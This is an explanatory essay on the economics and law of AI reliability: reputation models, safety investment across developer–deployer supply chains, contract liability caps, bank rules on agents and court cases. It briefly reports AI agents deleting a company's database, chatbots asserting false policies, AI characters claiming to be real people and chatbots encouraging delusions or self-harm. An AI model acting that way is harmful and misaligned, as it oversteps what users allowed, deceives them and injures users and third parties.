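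Reputation works imperfectly even for sellers with healthy profits. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) showed that it rewards quality only after a delay, so a seller that sets quality once and for all chooses a lower level than it would if buyers could see quality immediately. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studied buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after use. He found that better sellers still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

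*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) presents a reputation model in which competing deployers buy answers from a developer's AI and resell them. Each deployer chooses how much to spend on checking answers. Its customers cannot observe this spending, but a customer who receives a hallucination leaves for good. Deployers check answers only if they can earn repeat business, and they then check more as the share of customers with a lot to lose increases. Customers in law and medicine should therefore get more careful products and pay more for them.

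In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, low-stakes customers gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucination, while high-stakes customers gain 3 and lose 10. The cheaper of the two available models hallucinates 20% of the time. A deployer using that model checks more as the share of high-stakes customers grows. Because everyone buys the same service at the same price, this increase stops almost exactly where a higher price would drive away the low-stakes customers. At that point the formula gives a hallucination rate of about 5%, although Iyidogan and Ozkes put it below 2%. When tolerant and demanding buyers share a product, the tolerant ones can thus limit its reliability, which gives developers and deployers a reason to offer professionals a separate, more careful service.

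The model's weak point is its assumption that customers notice every hallucination and never come back after one. Many people do not check their chatbot's sources, and the founder of PocketOS kept using AI agents after one deleted his company's database. Klein and Leffler's condition fails if customers stay whatever happens, because the developer then has no future profit at risk. It also fails for a catastrophe that would ruin the developer, because the developer cannot lose more than it has.

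### How the incentive passes from deployer to developer

Tsoy's model, in which accidents cost the developer money only through the fees that deployers will pay, has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

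Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples. The developer collects n of them (counting the model's initial safety as the first) and a deployer collects k. The developer's examples are less relevant to the deployer's particular business, so they count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The total effective amount is N = k + n^ρ, and accidents add this much to the deployer's cost of each unit it sells:

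accident cost = b ÷ N^β

Here b is the accident cost when N is 1, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as N grows. Gordon and Loeb proposed a formula of the same shape in 2002 for the risk of security breaches, so similar reasoning applies to security spending.

Two more symbols complete the deployer's decision. A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ is the price of one more training example. One more example saves the deployer βbA ÷ N^(β+1), and it keeps adding examples until that saving equals λ. This gives a target for the total:

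k_m = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer's own investment is whatever the developer has left undone:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Tsoy does not analyse buyer tolerance. But b, the deployer's loss from each accident, includes damage to its reputation, so b should be smaller when customers tolerate accidents. If β = 1, k_m is the square root of bA ÷ λ, so cutting b to a quarter of its former value halves k_m, for instance from 10,000 examples to 5,000. Accidents then happen twice as often. The deployer's total loss from accidents still halves, because it loses a quarter as much from each one, but anyone else the accidents hurt suffers twice as many of them.

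If a deployer bore all the damage instead of a fifth of it, b would be five times as large. By the same formula, the deployer's target would be about 2.2 times as high, and accidents would be less than half as frequent.

Greater tolerance (a lower b) reduces the developer's investment only when the developer has done enough that deployers add no safety work of their own. While deployers are still adding some, the developer's examples reduce the number they need to collect. The value of that saving depends on the cost of examples, not on b, so greater tolerance makes deployers cut back but doesn't change the developer's investment. Once deployers add nothing, a fourfold fall in b reduces the number of examples the developer collects by about 60%, with β = 1 and ρ = ½.

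Competition pushes deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between deployers. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each deployer aims for about 53% more safety than would maximise the industry's profits. That is still about 3% less than the level that would maximise the sum of those profits and customers' gains from cheaper products. Deployers exceed this higher level only when there are more of them or their products are more alike.

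But adding competitors also reduces each deployer's sales, which gives it less reason to invest. In the same example, going from two deployers to ten lowers the target by a third. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) distinguishes competition on price from competition on quality. Stronger price competition leads deployers to use less data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. That can reduce the developer's profits, whereas stronger quality competition always increases them. Buyers' tolerance of unreliable products could therefore affect investment by shifting competition from quality to price.

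The developer may invest too little even when its deployers do not. Its safety work benefits all of them, and together they would pay for more of it. But each deployer negotiates its own fee after the work is done, so the developer gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer has half the bargaining power, ρ is ½, and deployers pay a flat fee and still add examples of their own. The developer then collects a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profits. With per-token fees and five moderately similar deployers, it collects about 18%, because a per-token fee makes each extra sale more expensive for the deployer and leaves less for the developer to claim.

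Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests. This holds only if deployers find it hard to switch. If they could switch freely, price competition would leave developers with no profit from serving them.

These results apply to frequent, fairly minor accidents such as bad advice or offensive replies. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the mathematics requires b to be small compared with the deployers' profit margins. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. When an appendix includes this harm, the best level of investment can be lower, because safer products have lower costs and sell more, and if some accidents are unavoidable, higher sales bring more of them. Neither measure counts harm to third parties separately, so deployers could invest "too much" by Tsoy's standards and still too little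 to protect third parties.

### Why a weak safety rule might backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a simpler supply chain, with one developer and one deployer, and reaches a more pessimistic result. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue, then the developer sets an initial level of safety, which the deployer can raise. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the final level is proportional to the extra revenue that each unit of safety earns, so if buyers become half as sensitive to safety, the product becomes half as safe.

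With an equal split and all other quantities set to 1, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. The product would therefore already satisfy a rule requiring the deployer, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. Yet such a rule lets the developer do nothing and leave the deployer to meet the requirement alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the deployer's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and safety falls to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further, because any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 in this example lowers safety to the legal minimum. A rule set at 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter.

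Requirements on both companies can instead raise both safety and profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much without the requirements, but neither could trust the other to do its share.

In Tsoy's model, a weak requirement on deployers changes nothing and a strict one never reduces investment, though it may deter some companies from using AI. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their quadratic costs and to their leaving out competition between deployers and the negotiation of fees. The cost assumption matters because it determines how a deployer responds when the developer invests less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts its own effort ends up with a less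 safe product and less revenue. The legal minimum removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's deployers fill the gap without a legal minimum, because they are aiming for a fixed total and each extra training example costs them the same.

The result also depends on whether the developer and deployer make their deal before or after the developer invests. If the revenue shares are already fixed, the developer can leave work to the deployer without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates after investing, so deployers pay it less if it leaves them more work. Developers that price a finished model at release are closer to Tsoy's case, while a partnership that fixes each side's share before the next model exists is closer to the case in which a weak rule backfires.

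## What do AI contracts promise when the product is wrong?

A developer that must pay for its product's mistakes has a reason to prevent them even if its customers would never leave. The contract customers accept when they sign up mostly determines how much the developer must pay them.

### How a seller sheds the cost of errors

A warranty is a promise about a product that costs the seller money if it proves untrue. US law adds some warranties to a sale even when the seller never mentioned them, mainly through the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every state has adopted. Under section 2-314, a merchant who sells goods promises that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. Lawyers call this the implied warranty of merchantability.

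Section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim this warranty, either by mentioning merchantability or by using a phrase such as "as is", which tells buyers that they take the product with its faults. A written disclaimer that mentions merchantability must be conspicuous, which is why parts of AI contracts are in capitals. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use "ALL CAPS to explain this, to make sure that you see it".

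Section 2-719 covers what a buyer can recover when a seller breaks a warranty. The contract may limit the buyer to a refund or repair. It may also exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a fault, such as lost profits). A court can refuse to enforce that exclusion if it is unconscionable. The Code presumes that it is when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial. If the agreed remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for instance because the seller never manages to repair the product, the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to prevent this in their business terms by applying their limits even if a remedy fails in this way.

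The Code's rules on sales may not apply to AI products, because they cover goods, meaning movable things. Courts have usually treated software on a disk as goods, but an online model runs on the developer's computers, and the customer receives its answers but no copy of it. Many courts would call that a service. The buyer of a service gets no warranty of merchantability, and the seller owes at most reasonable care and whatever the contract promises. Developers disclaim the warranty anyway, in case a court treats the product as goods.

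Buyer tolerance could also weaken the warranty itself. One of the Code's tests of merchantability is whether goods would "pass without objection in the trade". If the whole trade accepts chatbots that make things up, a buyer will struggle to show that an invented answer made the product unmerchantable.

### Where European law sets limits

Consumers in Europe keep more of their rights. Under the EU's Directive 93/13/EEC, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it makes the contract significantly unbalanced against them. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly. A 2019 directive requires digital content and services to be fit for their normal purposes. A seller is exempt only if it tells the consumer about a specific shortfall and the consumer separately and expressly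 accepts it, so a general warning in the terms of use is not enough. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, and sellers cannot contract out of this requirement.

These laws also refer to what a consumer can reasonably expect, so if consumers come to tolerate errors, the standard could fall in Europe too. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

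Businesses get less protection. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject unreasonable limits on liability in a company's standard terms. But Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* put British business customers under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin, so a British firm may not be able to rely on that Act.

### What the standard terms promise

The table compares four developers' standard terms, excluding any that large customers negotiate. The entries for OpenAI's business customers come from the May 2025 version of its agreement. The entries for Google, Microsoft's business customers and Microsoft's cap on claims by individuals reflect the companies' general US terms in 2025.

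| Developer and customer | Accuracy | Liability cap | Indemnity for the customer | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | No promise | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None | No promise |
| OpenAI, businesses | No promise, but the service must match its documentation | 12 months' payments | Intellectual property claims | Not in the warranty |
| Anthropic, individuals | No promise | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None | No promise |
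| Anthropic, businesses | No promise | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | No promise |
| Microsoft, individuals | No promise | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | None | No promise |
| Microsoft, businesses | No promise | 12 months' fees | Copyright claims | 99.9% for OpenAI models on its cloud |
| Google, individuals | Reasonable skill and care | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | None | No promise |
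| Google, businesses | No promise | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Set separately for each service |

None of the four contracts promises correct answers. Google promises to use reasonable skill and care, but its model can still be wrong when it does. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell individuals to check the output's accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic's business terms require customers to warn their own users not to rely on Claude's factual statements without checking them.

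Uptime is the share of time a service is available. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The usual remedy is a credit against the bill, which may be far less than the downtime cost the customer.

OpenAI promises its business customers that the service will match its documentation. This helps a customer if an advertised function is missing, but it gives little protection against a wrong answer if the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes. The contract protects customers more against security failures than against inaccurate answers. It normally excludes liability for lost profits, but not when OpenAI breaks its security commitments. Even then, liability is capped at 12 months' payments. The cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

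Customers also indemnify developers. Under OpenAI's business terms, a deployer must cover, without a cap, OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the deployer's application. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives harmful legal advice and the victim sues OpenAI. The agency may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, while its own claim against OpenAI for the bad advice remains capped at a year's payments. Anthropic's business customers must cover only claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break its rules, but individuals must cover any claim arising from their use of Claude.

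TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, published figures on AI vendors' terms through Stanford University's CodeX centre in March 2025. It found that 88% of vendors capped their liability, 33% offered an indemnity against intellectual property claims, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. TermScout used contracts it had collected, so the figures may not represent the whole market, but they suggest that the largest developers' terms are more generous than most.

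Software sellers limited their liability before AI, and they still do. *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, a record of one such clause in OpenAI's terms by the automated tracker ConductAtlas, reports that type of clause on 292 of 352 online platforms (83%). Many of those platforms do not sell AI. AI developers seem to have adopted the software industry's usual terms, so the terms are weak evidence of how reliable the developers think their models are.

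### A $2 million loss

Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an AI product and loses $2 million because of an error. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the company can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss, and must absorb the remaining $1.94 million.

The buyer is unlikely to recover even the 3%. It must first show that the developer broke a promise or a legal duty, which is hard when the contract offers the product "as is" and disclaims accuracy. Even if the buyer succeeds, the contract may exclude much of the loss, and the cap applies only to the rest. Anthropic's business terms, for example, exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data.

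The cap also weakens liability as a reason for the developer to prevent the loss. If the error has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, of which the developer would pay at most $600. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5,000 a year would be worthwhile, but liability would give the developer almost no reason to provide it. The developer could still profit from selling the safeguard, because the buyer should be willing to pay up to $19,400 a year for it.

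That sale depends on the buyer knowing about the risk, as Michael Spence argued in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). If buyers judge the chance of failure correctly, they pay more for a safer product, and competition gives them the reliability they want whoever bears the loss. If they underestimate it, they pay too little for reliability or a warranty, and making the producer liable can correct this. A liability cap should therefore do little damage to everyday accuracy, which buyers can learn about. It matters more for rare, expensive failures, such as an agent deleting a database.

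### Microsoft's "entertainment purposes only" clause

The best-known AI disclaimer appeared in Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. The terms took effect on 24 October 2025 and applied to individuals' personal use. They did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in Microsoft's office software, unless that product's own terms said so.

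Social media users noticed the sentence in 2026, when Microsoft was already facing complaints about how heavily it was building Copilot into Windows. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports that Microsoft told PCMag the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, that it no longer reflected how people use the product, and that the next update would change it. Anyone citing the clause should therefore check the current terms.

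Microsoft's explanation is only partly convincing. ITPro found that the company's terms had mentioned entertainment since 2023, but the earlier sentence said that the services "are for entertainment purposes". Microsoft added the word "only" later, and it said that the rewrite that produced the October 2025 terms would make them clearer.

The phrase could matter in court because merchantability depends on a product's ordinary purpose. A wrong answer about tax law is a defect in a product meant to give advice, but hardly one in a product meant for entertainment. A court would probably also look at how Microsoft advertised Copilot and what people used it for, so the clause might have protected the company less than it seems to.

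### Do warranties signal quality or divide risk?

In one theory, buyers can judge a product's quality by its warranty. A reliable product costs less to guarantee than an unreliable one, so only the seller of the reliable product can afford a generous guarantee. Spence's 1977 paper includes this idea, and Sanford Grossman developed it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about a seller that offers less than a full warranty, so sellers of good products offer a full one.

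Suppose the accounting firm that uses AI for client letters can choose between a careful developer's product, with errors in 2.5% of letters, and a careless developer's, with errors in 5%. If both developers repay the firm's $500 loss from every missed error, either product is worth $16 per letter to the firm, which is the $20 of work saved less the $4 cost of checking. The careful developer pays out an average of $2.50 per letter and the careless one $5. The careful developer therefore earns $2.50 more per letter, exactly what its extra reliability is worth to the firm, even though the firm cannot tell which product is better.

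The warranty leaves the firm with no reason to check the letters, even though checking is the cheapest safeguard anyone has. If the firm stops checking, it saves $4 per letter, but the careless developer's payouts rise from $5 to $25 and the careful developer's from $2.50 to $12.50.

The legal scholar George Priest addressed this problem with a rival theory in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981). He argued that a warranty assigns each risk to whichever party can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. For example, a manufacturer covers defects in a washing machine's motor but excludes damage from commercial use, which the owner controls. Priest examined warranties on a range of consumer products and found that his theory explained their exclusions better than the signalling theory did.

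AI contracts give little support to the theory that warranties signal quality, at least on accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed far less often than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the theory held, Google could guarantee Argon's answers to show its advantage over OpenAI. But Google's standard business terms contain no such guarantee, and both companies cap their liability at 12 months' payments. These contracts cover many products, so they could not easily reflect the strengths of one model. A developer could still signal quality by offering a separate guarantee.

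Priest's theory explains the terms better. Developers promise uptime and security measures, which they control, and leave the customer to decide which answers need checking. But the terms would also be uniform if buyers never read them, or if no developer offered anything better. The contracts that large buyers negotiate are a stronger test, because those buyers read the terms and can ask for changes.

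### Why developers cover copyright claims

Developers treat copyright differently from accuracy. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google all offered customers some protection against copyright claims over AI output, and Anthropic joined them, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The protection generally did not cover users of free products. OpenAI's *Service Terms* indemnify business customers for their use and distribution of output, and its business agreement does not cap that indemnity.

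Developers cover infringement claims partly because they chose the training data, which their customers cannot inspect. Customers remain responsible for what they control. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own data, the customer's changes to the output, or a use the customer should have known would infringe someone's rights. It also excludes claims over patented inventions in the output and trademark claims over the output's use in trade.

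Copyright claims are also easier to insure than errors. A court decides whether the customer infringed a copyright and how much it owes, whereas the loss from a wrong sentence in a summary can range from nothing to a very large sum, depending on the reader. Errors happen every day, but few ordinary business customers appear to have faced copyright suits over AI output. A developer already defending its training methods in court can reuse much of that work to defend a customer. Anthropic's terms let it control the customer's defence, including the choice of lawyers and, with some limits, the settlement.

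Competition probably mattered too. Companies that worried about lawsuits could put off using AI, and once some developers offered to take on that risk, their rivals had a reason to match them. This supports the view that developers respond when buyers refuse to accept a risk. It also shows that a contract can give a developer a reason to care about third parties, in this case writers and artists. The developer can reduce the risk of claims by licensing its data or by stopping its models from copying, although it may find it cheaper to pay the occasional claim.

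### Agents that act on the customer's behalf

It makes less sense to hold customers responsible for errors when the product acts before anyone can check, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. Yet Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", the operations Claude carries out for them, while warning that these may not work as intended. Microsoft's Copilot terms make users "solely responsible" for such actions and their consequences.

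The best defence of these terms is that the customer decides how much access to give the agent. For example, when Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, it limited their access. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

Some American banks have instead shut agents out or tried to pass the risk to their customers. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). He also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give an agent access (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) took this to mean that customers who hand over their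 login details would bear any financial losses the agent caused. Dimon's spoken warning was not in itself a contract term.

Wells Fargo changed its online banking terms, effective 24 November, to make customers responsible for what their agents do, even when the agents make mistakes (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). By the end of the month, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable (*JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

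The banks have more than one motive. Bank of America said it would keep its restrictions while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. But US lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-interest accounts (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Several of the banks are building their own AI assistants.

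It is unclear whether the banks can enforce such terms. Federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract cannot waive this protection. The limit is $50 if the customer quickly reports a stolen card or password. But a transfer normally counts as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a person under this rule. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law.

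If the terms hold, a customer's contracts with their bank and the AI developer could leave them bearing most of a loss. Suppose someone who pays $20 a month for Claude lets it pay bills, it sends $5,000 to the wrong account, and the bank refuses a refund. Anthropic caps its liability to consumers at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so the customer could recover at most $120 from Anthropic.

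Customers who understand this may demand better safeguards or refuse to give agents access to their money, which would give developers more reason to invest in safety. Customers who never read the terms will carry on as before, but blocking agents affects them too. It also threatens products such as Meta's Muse, an agent that offers advice based on a customer's financial accounts. Meta told Fortune that it is developing a standard way for agents to identify themselves to companies, although it did not present this as a response to JPMorgan.

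In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company noted that its agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and that a deletion or a payment may be hard to reverse. It also said the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

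Companies list many risks in their prospectuses that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Still, a developer that expects its liability caps to fail against some claims has more reason to prevent accidents than its contracts alone would give it. The caps offer the least protection against claims from people who never accepted them, such as the drivers whose bookings PocketOS lost.

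## When can people harmed by faulty AI make its developer pay?

No contract stops the drivers whose bookings PocketOS lost from suing Anthropic or the maker of Cursor, but they would probably recover nothing. People who have no contract with the company they are suing usually need a claim in tort, the law of wrongful harm. American tort law has a rule against recovering purely financial losses, and American courts have doubted whether software is a product. Claimants must also prove what caused the harm. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 remove some of these obstacles, but they would not help the drivers.

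### Why American software makers have seldom paid

A buyer's first obstacle is usually the contract, which excludes or caps what the seller owes. Buyers who sue in tort instead face the economic loss rule, under which someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to property other than the product, generally cannot recover it by claiming negligence or a defective product. In 1986 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to companies that had chartered oil tankers with faulty turbines. The turbines had damaged only themselves, and the court reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves by negotiating a warranty.

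People who have no contract with the developer cannot bargain for protection, but courts often apply the rule to them too, because one accident can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019. A driver who had to pay for a taxi because PocketOS lost a booking is in much the same position. Courts make exceptions, for instance for careless statements that the claimant relied on, and they disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property.

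An injured person can try a claim under strict liability, which requires payment for harm from a defective product even without proof of carelessness. Strict liability covers products but not services, and many courts have expected a product to be a physical object. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes why this makes the rule hard to apply to information. Readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* fell severely ill after using it to pick mushrooms, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because ideas are not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and it is hard to say whether the system's answer was more like the book or the charts.

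Sharkey argues that courts should instead ask whether a company mass-produces something that could cause widespread harm. Under this test, ChatGPT is a product, while a model trained to imitate one law firm's work may be closer to a service.

Even if a court accepts that AI is a product, the claimant may have to show something close to carelessness. American courts mostly reserve true strict liability for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint, such as a cracked bottle. A hallucination comes from the design, and for design defects most courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Some also require the claimant to point to a safer design that would have kept the benefits. Such a design is fairly easy to identify when the product lacked a simple safeguard, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a database. It is much harder to identify when the complaint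 is that an agent makes too many mistakes, because the leading developers' agents are about equally unreliable.

It can also be hard to prove what caused the loss. Several companies' products may have caused it together, as they did at PocketOS. The companies hold the records of what happened, and a model given the same instructions again may do something different. When the fault is a security flaw, a criminal has often contributed to the harm too. A victim of identity theft may have had personal data in several leaked databases and be unable to tell which one the thief used.

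### The argument over software liability since 2023

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop software sellers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Companies that followed recognised secure development practices would get a safe harbour from liability. Volunteers who write open-source components would not be liable for what others built with those components.

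No such law had passed when the administration left office in January 2025. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to require federal software suppliers to submit evidence that they had followed secure practices. Since then, most developments in liability have come from the courts.

Supporters of liability argue that a developer can usually prevent a flaw more cheaply than its customers can guard against it. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information. Suits over medicines have exposed dangers that emerged only after regulators approved the drugs, and Sharkey expects AI lawsuits to do the same while regulators know too little to write detailed rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who is more concerned about employers, points out in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company that must pay for its employees' mistakes but not its AI's has a reason to replace the employees.

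Opponents of liability reply that nobody can write complex software without flaws, that criminals and careless customers often share the blame, and that juries are poorly equipped to decide how much security is enough. Small companies may also struggle to get insurance. A safe harbour protecting developers that meet a set standard would address some of these objections, but if paperwork is enough to meet the standard, a developer can get the protection without making its product safer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, considers two possible outcomes of the current wave of lawsuits. Claimants' early victories may come to nothing, or their lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

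Opponents of developer liability can also argue that a firm that knowingly buys a cheap, faulty product has accepted the risk. This argument has some force when the firm bears the loss, but none when the loss falls on someone who had no part in the purchase.

### What courts have decided about AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a rare case of a customer recovering a purely financial loss caused by a chatbot. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after they had travelled. Air Canada then refused to give him the discount. According to Schneier, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

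British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. A careless statement of this kind is one of the exceptions to the rule on financial loss. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. It had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. It concerned a deployer and its own customer, and did not address whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from the chatbot's supplier.

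The most important American ruling on whether AI is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with AI characters on the company's app. The app was then rated as suitable for children of 12 and over. Garcia alleged that many of its characters insisted they were real people. Character Technologies replied that its app was not a product and that the constitutional right to free speech barred her claims.

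The judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore sue over the design, such as a failure to check users' ages. The mushroom pickers lost because of the same distinction, but under this ruling a developer can't use it to escape every claim about a chatbot.

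Google, also a defendant, argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court still let Garcia pursue it as the maker of a component, on the theory that Google had helped build its model into the product. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this as one of the central questions in the case. If other courts agree, a developer could be liable to people hurt by a deployer's product, regardless of its contract with the deployer.

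At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of earlier decisions against social media companies, but those decisions conflict. According to Sharkey, one California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products, while a federal court in the same state treated several of their features as products.

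People can sue over false statements that an AI system makes about them without having to show that the software counts as a product. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected such a claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it. The court reasoned partly that, because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT's known unreliability therefore helped protect OpenAI from a claim by someone who had not chosen to use the product.

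A court in Munich has taken almost the opposite view. In January 2026, two related publishing companies found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams, claiming that they lured customers into subscription traps and often changed their names to avoid being traced. The publishers said the AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search that produced these claims. When the publishers complained by email, Google referred them to an online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information.

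The Munich regional court held on 28 May 2026 that Google's AI Overviews were the company's own content, so Google could not use the protection that EU law gives to hosts and search engines (LG München I, 2026). The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and had no duty to act until someone told it of an obvious violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews had their own wording and included claims that appeared in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also rejected the defence that users can check the answers.

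The judgment forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, and Google could be fined up to €250,000 each time it does. It is an interim order and awards no damages. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

If the ruling stands, Google will have a strong reason to reduce errors about third parties. Schneier's estimate of 16,000 faulty AI Overviews a second is too high, because it applies an error rate of about 10% to all five trillion searches a year, and not every search produces an overview. Most errors also harm nobody. But Google still produces too many summaries to rely on correcting each false accusation after a complaint.

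### State lawsuits and bills in Congress

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

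The suits are at an early stage. When a state sues under its consumer protection law, the economic loss rule usually doesn't prevent it from seeking penalties and changes to a company's practices. The penalties don't necessarily go to the victims, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face breach.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their contracts to take that right away. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about its model. The professional would still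 be responsible to the patient or client. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

A third proposal would have limited liability indirectly by suspending the states' power to regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

### Software becomes a product in the EU

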